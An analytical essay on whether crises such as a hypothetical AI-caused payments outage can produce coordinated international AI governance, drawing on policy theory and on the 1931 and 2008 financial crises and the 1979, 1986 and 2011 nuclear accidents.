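# Whether a crisis can produce coordinated AI governance when institutions have been weakened

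## What a crisis can change, and what capacity to coordinate means

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, tests and institutions through which governments, and to some extent companies, control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is national. It becomes coordinated when several governments apply the same rules, or accept each other's tests and judgements, so that a developer cannot escape a requirement by moving to another country. Very little binding coordination of this kind exists outside Europe, and many people expect a serious accident or attack to produce it where diplomacy has not. Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, thinks breaking the deadlock will probably take a major disruption. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis".

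Even if that is right, the condition of the institutions when the crisis arrives may matter a good deal. Suppose an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own) goes wrong while maintaining software at a payments company, and card payments fail in twelve countries for four days. The model came from an American developer, ran in a data centre in Ireland, and did most of its damage in Brazil and Indonesia. In one scenario, ten countries have AI security institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) that share their test methods, the developer has a standing duty to hand over its logs, and officials have spent two years drafting a rule for agents with access to payment systems. In the other, the same institutes exist, but two have lost half their staff, one large state has stopped attending the meetings, and nobody has drafted a rule. Would the same outage lead to joint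 rules in both scenarios?

One view is that a crisis can produce coordinated AI governance even when institutions have been weakened, because frightened ministers will build whatever they lack. Another is that governments will agree on joint rules only if institutions are still strong, and that otherwise each will restrict whatever it can reach. A pessimist would say that governments won't coordinate in either case, because the large powers compete over AI and will not bind themselves. Political scientists have three theories about crises that help in choosing between these views, though none settles the question.

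### How crises change policy

John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a neglected problem. Thomas Birkland later defined the term in a way researchers could measure. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes such an event as sudden and fairly rare, causing harm or revealing possible future harm, affecting a definable place or community, and becoming known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much effect one will have. The wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez off Alaska in 1989 ended a long stalemate in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act the next year. School shootings in the United States also get onto the political agenda, but they do not often change the law.

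Kingdon's version of the idea was looser, and Birkland (2018) argues that it was too broad. But the narrower version excludes some very large crises. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues tested it on COVID-19, which was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts, and found that the pandemic took over the congressional agenda anyway. They propose sorting crises by how fast the signs of harm pile up and how long the harm lasts, and suggest that a fast, long crisis opens several chances for action, while a short one opens only one. AI could produce either kind, such as a year of mounting fraud or a four-day outage.

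Kingdon's larger theory of those chances describes three streams that run through politics more or less independently: problems that compete for attention, proposals that experts work on whether or not anyone is listening, and politics proper, meaning elections, interest groups and the public mood. Policy changes when someone joins the three during a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis stress is often brief in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. The EU's AI Act illustrates this fairly well. The European Commission proposed it in 2021. After ChatGPT drew attention to the problem in late 2022, legislators hurried to add rules for generative AI to the existing proposal, and the Act passed in 2024. The EU would probably have passed some AI law anyway, but the window changed its contents.

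Later scholars split the window in two. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes an agenda window, in which a problem is matched with a proposal, and a decision window, in which politicians bargain over whether to adopt it. According to one recent account, the agenda window produces only a commitment to act, with the proposal still unfinished. This pattern fits international summits well. A declaration in the week after the payments outage would show that the agenda window had opened, but it would be weak evidence that the decision window had.

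The third theory comes from historians of institutions. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a later outcome. Their example is Germany in January 1933. Democracy was past saving by then, on the account they follow, but a military regime was still possible in place of a Nazi one, and the decision lay with about a dozen men. They also offer a rough measure of how critical a juncture was:

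$$C = \frac{P_1 - P_0}{1 - \ln P_1} \times \ln\frac{T_1}{T_0}$$

Here $P_0$ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, $P_1$ its probability afterwards, $T_0$ the length of the juncture, and $T_1$ the time from its end to the outcome. A decision that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 scores 0.33 on the first factor, while one that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 scores about 0.05. Capoccia and Kelemen do not intend the formula for calculating real scores, since nobody knows the probabilities, but it is a useful reminder that a disaster deserves little credit for joint rules that were nearly certain the day before.

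They make two further points that matter for AI. First, a critical juncture need not end in change, because people may seriously consider an alternative and then restore the old arrangement. Leaving out these near misses would bias any comparison of crises towards those that produced change. Second, a critical juncture for one institution may not be one for another. The payments outage could transform a national regulator but leave international arrangements unchanged.

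### What follows for institutions that already exist

The theories differ on which of the two worlds is more likely to coordinate after a crisis. Birkland's work suggests it is the prepared one. According to Signé, Birkland found that focusing events do not automatically open policy windows, and that much depends on how clear the causes and harms are and on whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues add the character of the agencies involved, existing laws, and whether the problem falls within one policy field or several. A payments failure caused by an AI agent falls within at least three (finance, cybersecurity and AI). Kingdon's theory also favours the prepared world, because a window is too short for anyone to write a good proposal from nothing.

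The theory of critical junctures seems to imply the opposite. In a juncture the usual constraints loosen, so existing institutions should matter less than in normal times and the choices of a few powerful people should matter more. Capoccia and Kelemen criticise earlier scholars for explaining what happened in a juncture by the conditions that preceded it. On this view, one or two determined presidents could establish joint rules even in the second world. Rinscheid, Eberlein and colleagues (2020) take a position in between, arguing that people's choices do matter in a juncture but that existing lines of conflict in the field condition what those people can do. This seems more likely for AI, because a president can restrict a model at home within days but cannot order a foreign government to trust American evidence about what the model did.

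History gives some support to the "ministers will build it" answer. Chesterman points out that the League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In each case states built something large where earlier institutions had failed or had never existed. But it took world wars, and the atomic agency opened only in 1957, twelve years after the bombings. Chatham House concludes that ordinary crises speed up the use of existing channels and rarely create new ones.

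The theories offer little help on two matters. The first is the number of governments involved. Kingdon based his framework on Washington. In *Adapting the Multiple Streams Framework to Polycentric Governance*, Breeck, Bandelow and colleagues (2026) studied bicycle policy shared between municipalities and found that the framework is of limited use where several independent centres make decisions in parallel. The same difficulty arises on a far larger scale when states negotiate over AI. Joint rules require decision windows in several capitals to be open at the same time. If five governments each had an independent 50% chance of being ready within the same three months, all five would be ready about 3% of the time. The chances are not really independent, because all five governments watched the same outage. Still, somebody has to set a date and put one text in front of everyone, and doing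 so is a large part of an international body's purpose.

The other gap in these theories is that they cover how much organisation exists when the event comes, but hardly cover whether it has been growing or shrinking. A body that has lost its capacity may behave differently from one that never had any. It may be easier to revive, because its treaty, its procedures and some of its experts remain. It may also be an obstacle, if governments keep referring the problem to it when it can no longer handle it, and see no need for a replacement. Only evidence from past cases can show which effect dominates.

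### Capacity and its loss

Institutional capacity here means the ability to detect, convene, draft, verify and enforce when a crisis comes. Detecting means noticing the event and finding its cause. In the payments case, someone must establish that an AI agent brought the system down, rather than a hacker or a faulty update. Convening means bringing together the governments and companies that matter, including those that distrust each other. Drafting means responding to the alarm with a text that states could apply. Verifying means checking, in a way outsiders accept, whether a company or a state keeps its promises. Enforcing means penalizing refusal with fines, loss of market access or a ban.

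A weakness early in this sequence tends to damage what comes later. If nobody can say what caused the outage, each government will draft rules against the cause it already suspected. A later weakness does not tend to damage the earlier steps, and many bodies detect and convene well without any power to enforce. One body does not need to do all five. National regulators can enforce rules that an international committee has drafted, provided that they trust the committee.

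Institutional decay is the loss of this capacity before the shock. Five indicators make it visible from outside.

| Indicator | What to look for before the crisis | What usually suffers first |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Falling funds after inflation; members who pay late or not at all | Detection, which needs money in quiet years |
| Staff | Smaller headcount; departures of senior technical people | Drafting and verification |
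| Membership | Withdrawals and empty seats, above all among states that lead the field | Convening |
| Mandate | Lost legal powers; subjects that the body may no longer examine | Enforcement |
| Trust from other states | Foreign authorities repeating work they used to accept | Verification |

Trust is the hardest of these to observe, and behaviour is better evidence of it than speeches. Some national authorities act as lead regulators, whose judgements other countries normally adopt. When those countries begin to run their own tests, trust has fallen, whatever their ministers say in public. The indicators can also conflict. A government may raise an institute's budget and narrow its mandate in the same year, or an institute's staff may shrink but improve.

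The timing of an institution's decline matters more than any single indicator of it. An institution that fails to respond well to a crisis loses money, members and trust, so anyone who measures its condition afterwards will nearly always find that it has weakened. Only losses from before the crisis can help explain the response.

### Classifying what comes afterwards

Responses to a crisis fall into four broad groups:

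- One central body or rulebook. States give the subject to a single institution or adopt a single set of rules, as if all twelve countries hit by the outage had signed the same code for AI agents.
- Several bodies acting together. Financial regulators, cybersecurity agencies and AI institutes keep their separate powers but share evidence and fit their rules to each other.
- Central control within states but a split between them. Each government tightens its grip at home, and the national rules diverge or conflict.
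- No lasting change. Attention fades, or governments consider reform and return to the old arrangement.

The first two count as coordination. The second often involves what international relations scholars call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with none in charge of the others. Kal Raustiala and David Victor described one in 2004 for plant genetic resources. Chesterman notes that scholars have since argued over whether the lack of a hierarchy belongs in the definition. Overlapping institutions can learn from each other's experiments, but they can also let a company or a state choose the most lenient one. Whether they are fragmented therefore depends on whether they act on each other's findings, not on how many there are.

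The third group is the easiest to misread because the response looks decisive in each country, with a new agency, new powers and perhaps a new law. A newspaper reader in any one country would conclude that the crisis had worked. You can see the split between countries only by comparing their responses.

Within each group, speed, legal force and durability need to be judged separately, because a measure often has one without the others. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted controls on the weights of certain advanced AI models (the numbers that make up a trained model). The rule was binding, but the next administration declined to enforce it and moved to rescind it. On human rights, governments deliberately began with undemanding commitments that many states would accept, and the norms grew in force over decades. European law also gained its strength slowly. The European Court of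 Justice ruled in 1963 and 1964 that individuals could rely on Community law in national courts and that it overrode conflicting national law, but according to Capoccia and Kelemen, the two doctrines were not secure across the member states until 1979.

A single score for "success" would hide differences in speed, legal force and durability, and would usually favour speed because it is the one visible in the first month. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues warn that passing a law after a disaster is no evidence that anyone has learned from it, because many such laws only send more money to existing programmes. Speed can be measured by the dates of the first joint commitment and the first rule in force, which may be years apart. Legal force depends on who can penalise whom. Durability takes longest to judge, and the main test comes when a government changes hands or when compliance first requires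 a powerful state to give up something it wants to keep.

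## Financial collapse in 1931 to 1933 and in 2008

Banking crises spread through most of the world economy in 1931 and again in 2008, and both started in much the same way. Banks had borrowed short-term from foreigners, who then withdrew their money, and central banks at home could not create the gold or dollars needed to repay them. Governments split into rival currency and trade blocs in the 1930s, but in 2008 they kept trade mostly open and then tightened bank rules together. Better institutions could explain the difference, but so could several other things that had changed.

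The two crises did about equal damage at first. A comparison on the economics website VoxEU found that industrial output fell at about the same rate in the twelve months after world output peaked in June 1929 and in April 2008, while trade fell faster after the 2008 peak. But in the 1930s trade shrank for three consecutive years, and American output in 1933 was more than a quarter below its 1929 level. After 2008 the recovery began within about a year. *Banking crises and the international monetary system in the Great Depression* (Moessner and Allen, 2010) cites an IMF estimate that world output fell by only 0.6% in 2009.

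### The tariff and the Creditanstalt

The Smoot-Hawley Act, the US tariff of June 1930, caused only a small part of the collapse in trade, though popular accounts of the 1930s often begin with it. The Act raised the average duty on taxed imports from 40% to 47%. US imports fell by 41% between the spring of 1930 and the summer of 1932, and they would have fallen by 38% without the new tariff schedules, according to an estimate reported by VoxEU. The Act also hurt US exports. *The Smoot-Hawley Trade War* (Mitchener, Wandschneider and O'Rourke, 2022) finds that exports to countries that retaliated fell by 28–32%. However, relatively few countries raised their tariffs in the months after the Act, according to *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression* (Eichengreen and Irwin, 2009). The Act's more important effect may have been diplomatic, because it helped to undermine talks on a tariff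 truce in Europe shortly before Europe needed one.

The crisis broke out in Vienna on 11 May 1931, when the Austrian authorities announced a rescue of the Creditanstalt, the country's largest bank, which had lost most of its capital. Within four days depositors had withdrawn a quarter of their money. Austria, like most trading countries, was on the gold standard. Its central bank promised to exchange schillings for gold at a fixed price, and had to hold a reserve of gold or foreign currency against the money it issued. It could print schillings to keep the Creditanstalt open, but the reserve shrank each time a depositor converted schillings into dollars, and only a loan from abroad could refill it quickly.

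### A bank for central banks

The obvious place for Austria to seek help was the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which had opened in 1930. By its own account, the BIS's job was to manage Germany's reparations for the First World War and, more generally, to promote cooperation between central banks. It had little money to lend and, according to Hansen (2008), had to coordinate many independent central banks, asking each whether it would take part. By the time it announced a credit of 100 million schillings ($14 million) on 31 May, the Creditanstalt had lost about half its deposits. Austria needed a second loan. France, which held 19% of the world's gold reserves, would contribute only if Austria gave up a planned customs union with Germany, and the loan never came.

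On 13 June the BIS asked its member central banks to pay into a Special Account, so that it would have money to lend at once, which it had lacked at the start of the crisis. Flores Zendejas and Nodari (2023), in *Central Bank Cooperation 1930-1932, A Reappraisal*, traced the replies in the archives. The New York Federal Reserve paid in about $9.7 million. The Bank of France offered $2 million and wanted to approve every loan, and the Bank of England would join only if other powerful central banks did. The Scandinavian central banks declined, as did those of Belgium, Switzerland and the Netherlands, although these three held far more reserves than their laws required. The president of the BIS, Gates McGarrah, complained privately that the Dutch and Swiss central banks were "growing wealthier thanks to the miseries of others". Lithuania, whose reserves were barely above the legal minimum, agreed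 to take part, but only to help countries with which it had normal political relations.

Historians have usually blamed the BIS for lending too little, too late. Flores Zendejas and Nodari think this is unfair, because its founders in 1930 did not design it as an emergency lender. They put more of the blame on governments, which controlled several central banks and kept them from depositing more with the BIS. The Bank of Italy, for example, needed Mussolini's approval for every decision. They also note that central banks lent each other more in 1931 than ever before, and Moessner and Allen's figures support this. Emergency lending across borders in 1931 was roughly 7% of short-term international debt, while the equivalent lending in 2008 peaked at about 2%. The definitions behind the older figure are unclear, but the total amount was probably not the main problem. The money came late and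 with political conditions, and it went to countries whose currencies people no longer trusted.

This was only partly a case of institutional decay, because the BIS had never had the capacity it lacked. But the informal cooperation between central banks that it was supposed to formalize had been weakening for about four years. That cooperation peaked in 1927, when the New York Federal Reserve cut its interest rate to relieve pressure on the pound. Benjamin Strong, who headed the New York Fed, died the next year, his successor was more interested in domestic matters, and the British and French central banks quarrelled over who should lead. The BIS's own decline came later. Central banks' balances there fell from 870 million Swiss francs to 464 million between August and December 1931, and its statutes barred it from using currencies that had left the gold standard. Those losses resulted from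 the crisis, so they cannot explain the weak response in May and June.

### From one system to several blocs

The panic reached Germany in the summer, and in July the government introduced exchange controls, which required people to get official permission to buy foreign currency. The controls trapped loans that British merchant banks had made to German firms, and investors began to doubt London's financial stability. Britain left the gold standard on 21 September 1931. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland followed within days, and Japan in December.

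As the pound fell, British goods became cheaper abroad, and countries still on gold responded with trade barriers. France, for example, put a 15% surcharge on British goods. The League of Nations counted 23 countries that raised their tariffs across the board in the sixteen months from September 1931, and 32 that introduced import quotas, licences or similar limits. By then there were three main blocs. One group let its currencies fall with the pound. Germany and much of Central Europe kept their official exchange rates and rationed foreign currency. France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland stayed on gold and used tariffs and quotas to limit imports. The volume of world trade fell by 25% between 1929 and 1933, and Eichengreen and Irwin cite an estimate that higher barriers caused somewhat less than half of the fall.

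They also found that countries that stayed on gold generally restricted trade more than countries that left it, with Britain as the main exception. A government that cannot cut interest rates or let its currency fall has few ways to fight unemployment, and blocking imports is one of them. By 1936 nearly every country had left gold, and exchange rates between the main currencies were roughly back where they started. If governments had agreed in 1931 to loosen monetary policy together, they could have reached much the same point about five years earlier, with far fewer trade barriers. They couldn't agree because they had different memories of inflation and different explanations of what had gone wrong.

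### The London conference of 1933

Governments tried to negotiate a way out of the crisis. Preparations for a World Economic Conference began in the autumn of 1932, and 65 nations came to London the following June, according to *'The Fetishes of So-Called International Bankers'* (2008). The United States had left the gold standard in April, so the most urgent question was whether to stabilize the dollar, the pound and the franc against each other during the conference. According to the encyclopedia article *London Economic Conference of 1933*, the US had offered a temporary agreement in May, but France had rejected it and demanded a permanent one. In June central bankers returned to the idea of a temporary agreement at the Bank of England and thought they were close to a deal.

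President Franklin Roosevelt's message, made public on 3 July, ended those talks. In *Wireless to the London Conference*, Roosevelt (1933) dismissed the deal as "a purely artificial and temporary experiment" that would help only a few nations, and argued that a country's well-being depended more on its internal economy than on its exchange rate. The Press reported in *Mr Roosevelt's View* (1933) that French newspapers called this a "declaration of monetary war". The conference continued until 27 July without an agreement on currencies.

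Roosevelt stopped a deal that the bankers thought they could reach, and he usually gets the blame, but France had turned down much the same offer two months earlier. The deal was also of doubtful value, since a fixed dollar could have kept the US from loosening monetary policy when it most needed to. Timing probably mattered more than either refusal. Two years after the Creditanstalt failed, each bloc had its own measures, and the industries they protected lobbied to keep them. In Ireland the protection of the 1930s lasted through the 1950s.

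### No leader, or the wrong system

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the international economic system broke down because no country was both able and willing to lead it by keeping its market open to other countries' goods in a slump and lending when nobody else would. Britain had done this before 1914 but could no longer afford to. The United States had the means but did not take on the role. It held $4.2 billion of gold at the end of 1930, 38% of the world total, and made $356 million in official international loans in 1931.

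In *Golden Fetters* (1992), Barry Eichengreen blamed the gold standard itself for spreading the slump from country to country and stopping central banks from responding. He argued that they could have escaped by loosening monetary policy at the same time, but war debts, reparations and conflicting theories prevented this.

Kindleberger and Eichengreen disagree most about what generous American lending would have achieved. In Kindleberger's view it could have stopped the panic, while in Eichengreen's it might only have kept countries tied for longer to a system that was deepening the depression. Countries that left gold early generally recovered early, which supports Eichengreen. But governments could have done more within the gold standard than they did. Moessner and Allen report Douglas Irwin's calculation that France and the United States could have released about a quarter of the world's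 gold and still backed their banknotes as fully as in 1928. Moessner and Allen calculate that this would have allowed central banks to provide roughly four times as much support in 1931 as they did, though they doubt that it would have been prudent, because the gold could have flowed out again at short notice. Eichengreen's account seems better at explaining why the depression was so deep and long, and Kindleberger's at explaining why nobody stopped the run in its first weeks, but under either account a stronger BIS would not have been enough.

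### Bretton Woods

In July 1944 delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods in New Hampshire and agreed within three weeks to create the International Monetary Fund, which would lend to countries short of foreign currency, and the World Bank. At the time the League of Nations was almost defunct, the gold standard had ended, and most trade was under wartime controls. The agreement shows that countries can sometimes set joint rules even when existing institutions are weak.

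American power explains much of the success. The United States held well over half of the world's monetary gold, its factories were undamaged, and Britain depended on its aid, so other delegations could negotiate the terms but could hardly walk away. The delegates also had a text to work from. Harry Dexter White at the US Treasury and John Maynard Keynes in London had begun drafting rival plans in 1941. Their governments published them in 1943, and experts agreed on a joint statement in April 1944, three months before the conference opened.

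Some of the expertise came from the League. Part of its economic staff had moved to Princeton in 1940 and spent the war studying what had gone wrong with currencies and trade in the interwar years. *International Currency Experience* (1944), written mostly by the economist Ragnar Nurkse, became a standard account of the failures that the new system was supposed to prevent. By then the League had lost its leading members and its political purpose, but its experts still had their data and worked together. This is some evidence that a failing institution can pass on its ability to draft rules even after it can no longer convene governments or enforce agreements.

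Bretton Woods is therefore a counterexample to the idea that coordination needs healthy institutions, but it is a poor model for a quick response. It came thirteen years after the Creditanstalt collapsed, and it took a world war to bring it about. It was also incomplete. The Soviet Union signed but never ratified the agreements, the main European currencies became convertible only at the end of 1958, and a planned International Trade Organization was never created because the US Congress would not approve it. The conference also recommended closing the BIS, but European central bankers kept it open, and in 1962 it joined a new network of credit lines between central banks that the Federal Reserve was setting up.

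### Dollars for the world's banks

By 2008 most large economies had floating currencies, so their central banks could create as much of their own money as they wanted. But central banks outside the United States could not create dollars, which many foreign banks had borrowed heavily. After Lehman Brothers, a large American investment bank, failed on 15 September, private lenders largely stopped lending dollars.

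The remedy was the central bank swap line. In a swap with the European Central Bank, the Federal Reserve provides dollars and receives euros of equal value. The European Central Bank lends the dollars to banks in Europe and bears the loss if one of them fails to repay. On an agreed date the two central banks reverse the swap at the original exchange rate, and the Federal Reserve receives interest. The Federal Reserve opened the first swap lines of this crisis in December 2007, with limits of $20 billion for the European Central Bank and $4 billion for the Swiss National Bank. On 13 and 14 October 2008 it removed the limits for the euro area, Britain, Switzerland and Japan. Borrowing through the swap lines peaked at $583.1 billion on 17 December.

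Moessner and Allen's comparison with 1931 shows that the largest difference was in how much money central banks created overall, most of it for their own banks:

| Measure | 1931 | 2008–09 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in short-term international debt | 36% in one year | 15% from peak to end of 2009 |
| Liquidity supplied, as a share of central bank assets | 3.8% | 28.5% |
| Liquidity supplied, as a share of commercial bank deposits | 1.0% | 5.5% |

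The first row doesn't show that the original shock was smaller in 2008, because good crisis management also reduces the measurable damage. Deposit insurance, which hardly existed in 1931, also helped a great deal in 2008 by giving most savers little reason to rush to withdraw their money.

The Federal Reserve's network of swap lines, set up in 1962, had grown to $30 billion by 1978. In the late 1990s, after the lines had gone unused for fifteen years, the Federal Reserve let all of them lapse except those with Canada and Mexico. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it opened lines with Europe and Britain for thirty days. Measured by membership and mandate, the network had almost vanished before 2008. It came back quickly because central bankers still knew how to run it and because each line needed the agreement of only two central banks. A treaty body whose members had left would be much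 harder to revive.

It also came back because the United States wanted it to. Moessner and Allen think that American officials saw dollar lending as serving their own interest, despite some opposition in Congress, and that the crisis would have been far worse if they had turned inward. The 2008 crisis cannot settle the argument between Kindleberger and Eichengreen, because it had both the willing leader that Kindleberger thought was missing in 1931 and the monetary freedom that Eichengreen thought essential.

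The United States also chose which central banks received swap lines, and only fourteen did. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve opened lines for Denmark, Norway and Sweden but not for Iceland. Of the seventeen economies whose central banks Moessner and Allen compare, only Iceland had to impose exchange controls to protect its banks.

### The G20 and the Financial Stability Board

The political response came through the G20, a group of nineteen large economies and the European Union whose finance ministers had met since 1999. The group's leaders first met in Washington in November 2008. In London in April 2009, they announced a $1.1 trillion package that included tripling the IMF's lending resources to $750 billion. That September, they made the G20 their main forum for economic cooperation.

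At the London summit, G20 leaders turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board. The G7 had set up the Forum in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, so that finance ministries, central banks and regulators could share information about risks. The Board took over the Forum's small secretariat, which the BIS hosts in Basel, and admitted every G20 country. It also gained a broader mandate to monitor the financial system and review its members' rules. It still has no treaty and cannot compel anyone. Its influence depends on members applying at home what they have agreed in Basel, so it is an example of several bodies acting together rather than of one central authority.

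Chatham House attributes the success of the 2008 response to four conditions, including harm shared by all the major economies and a clear understanding of the cause. Shared harm cannot be enough on its own, because in 1931 bank deposits fell in every large country for which figures exist, more widely than in 2008. A shared understanding of the cause is a more likely explanation. By 2008 central bankers had spent decades studying the 1930s and largely agreed that they should lend freely in a banking panic.

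Chatham House also finds that poorer countries had little influence on the new rules, although the crisis hurt them too. Most had no seat on the Board or on the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes international standards for banks. Excluding them probably made agreement faster, since a group of about twenty can agree on a text more quickly than the 65 delegations of 1933 could.

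### Basel III and its erosion

The largest joint rule to come out of the crisis was Basel III, which the Basel Committee published in December 2010. It raised the minimum share of a bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, with riskier ones counted more heavily) that must be funded by common equity, or shareholders' money, from 2% to 4.5%, plus a buffer of 2.5%. A bank with $100 billion of such assets therefore needed $7 billion of common equity instead of $2 billion. Basel III also limited total borrowing and required banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of withdrawals. The Committee produced this detailed text quickly, about two years after Lehman's collapse, partly because it had been writing such standards since the 1980s.

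The later stages have gone much more slowly. The Committee finished the last part, which set stricter limits on banks' use of their own risk models, in 2017. It asked members to apply it from 2022, then moved the date to 2023 because of the pandemic. The EU applied most of it in January 2025 but delayed the rules on trading risk until 2027, largely because it did not want its banks to face them before American banks did. Britain also postponed its version to 2027. US regulators proposed in 2023 to raise the capital requirements of large banks by about 16%, retreated after heavy lobbying, and had not adopted a final rule by the start of 2026. The United States has also loosened existing rules. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faces the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion of assets. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed five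 years later. In 2025 regulators relaxed an extra limit on borrowing by the largest US banks, effective April 2026.

Two books from 2014 reach opposite conclusions about the response as a whole. In *The System Worked*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that global economic governance succeeded because trade stayed open, output recovered much faster than in the 1930s, and regulators agreed on stricter rules. In *The Status Quo Crisis*, Eric Helleiner argued that very little had changed, because the Federal Reserve had done most of the rescuing, the dollar was as dominant as before, and the Financial Stability Board had almost no power. They disagree partly because Drezner asks whether the system prevented another depression, while Helleiner asks whether the crisis transformed the system.

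Where Helleiner and Drezner conflict, the dates support Helleiner on the emergency itself, because drawings on the swap lines peaked more than three months before the London summit. Drezner has the better case on trade, which collapsed and recovered without a general return to protectionism. The record on bank rules is mixed. The core of Basel III has survived for more than fifteen years and through several changes of government, longer than most joint responses to a crisis. But the parts not yet implemented in 2026 are those that would cost the largest American banks the most, and other governments have delayed theirs while they wait for the United States to act.

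## Nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

So much changed between the banking crises of 1931 and 2008 that it is hard to isolate the effect of better institutions. Nuclear power allows a closer comparison. Reactors melted down at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, and each time governments could turn to the same body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments adopted two binding treaties within five months of Chernobyl but agreed only on voluntary measures after the other two accidents.

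People who expect an AI disaster to produce treaties often cite Chernobyl. An essay on such warning shots in the newsletter The Option Space argues that without the IAEA, governments probably could not have responded to Chernobyl as they did, or at least not nearly as fast. Three Mile Island and Fukushima help test that claim.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted after a cooling failure that the operators did not understand. The containment building kept in nearly all the radiation and nobody was injured, but about 140,000 people fled the area. President Carter's commission of inquiry prompted the national regulator to reform operator training and emergency planning. In December 1979 the power companies set up their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which wrote standards, inspected its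 members' plants and let each company see how the others performed. This made companies answerable to their rivals, as well as to the government, for badly run plants.

The response at the IAEA in Vienna was much weaker, according to David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997). Sigvard Eklund, the agency's director general, wanted one treaty on prompt notification of accidents and another on mutual assistance. The Board of Governors, which represents the member states, rejected both because it thought guidelines would be enough. France, West Germany, Canada and Britain stressed that national authorities were ultimately responsible for safety. The Board was also cautious about paying for more safety staff. Fischer, who was a senior official at the agency until 1981, observes that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance until things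 went badly, and then gave it a larger role. Three Mile Island was apparently not serious enough to bring about that change, since it harmed nobody abroad.

Governments did accept voluntary programmes. From 1982 a country could invite an Operational Safety Review Team, typically made up of five or six foreign experts and two or three IAEA staff. The team spent about three weeks at a plant and sent its recommendations to the government. The first team went to South Korea in 1983. That year the IAEA also opened an incident reporting system to all its members. The agency had wanted one for years but met resistance, apparently because companies considered the information confidential.

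The rejected treaties became guidelines. The IAEA published one set on emergency assistance in January 1984 and followed it with *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). The Soviet Union helped draft the guidelines on reporting accidents, according to the Los Angeles Times article *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), but it did not follow them when its reactor at Chernobyl exploded.

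### Five months in 1986

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the plant's safety equipment until the diesel generators started. To keep the reactor running at low power, they withdrew most of its control rods and switched off several safety systems. When power began to surge, they dropped the rods back in, which probably made the surge worse because of a fault in their design that engineers had found at another Soviet reactor in 1983. Within seconds, power reached roughly a hundred times its normal level, and two explosions destroyed the reactor.

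Moscow did not tell other countries about the Chernobyl accident for nearly three days. The National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986) records that on 28 April the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, heard that one worker had died, another was missing and all work had followed the regulations. It decided to prepare a press announcement. That same morning, workers arriving at the Forsmark power station in Sweden set off its radiation monitors. Staff found contamination on the ground outside, and radiation was soon found to have risen along the whole Swedish east coast, according to Jensen and Lindhe's *Monitoring the fallout*. The first warning to the outside world came from a national power station, without any involvement by the IAEA.

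Political support for a treaty came quickly from both sides of the Cold War. On 5 May the G7, the seven largest Western economies, issued its *Statement on the Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* (1986), which criticised Soviet silence and called for a convention on reporting accidents that would build on the IAEA's guidelines. Hans Blix, Eklund's successor, was in Moscow within days. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, then wrote to him supporting accident notification, mutual assistance and a larger IAEA budget. The *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev* (1986) also suggested that the agency's safety recommendations might need international verification, which went well beyond anything the Board had accepted in 1979.

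On 21 May the Board called for a drafting group. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and had agreed on both texts by 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The member states adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and 50 countries signed immediately. The notification convention could enter into force just a month later because its drafters had required only the consent of three states and a wait of 30 days.

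The experts finished both texts ten days before Soviet scientists came to Vienna to explain the accident at a meeting from 25 to 29 August. The scientists were surprisingly frank about the reactor's defects. But the drafters were writing rules about warning and helping other countries, so they had not needed to know why the reactor exploded. They only needed to know that radiation had come from a Soviet reactor and that nobody had been told. Rules on reactor design would have required much more agreement about the cause.

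### What the two conventions require

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to report an accident "forthwith" if radiation has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another country. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then promptly supply the data its neighbours need to protect themselves, such as the likely cause, the size and composition of the release, and the weather forecast. It can contact them directly or through the IAEA.

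The country that has the accident first judges whether the radiation could matter abroad. Three Mile Island would not have triggered the duty to report, and neither would a meltdown that contaminated only the country's own cities. The Netherlands proposed that governments voluntarily report any accident requiring emergency measures outside the plant, but the conference referred this and similar proposals to the Board. States may report other accidents, and the five countries with declared nuclear weapons promised to disclose weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbour.

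The assistance convention requires even less. A state that receives a request for help must quickly say whether it can help, but it does not have to do so. The requesting state directs the work on its territory, gives foreign helpers legal immunity and pays for any help not offered free.

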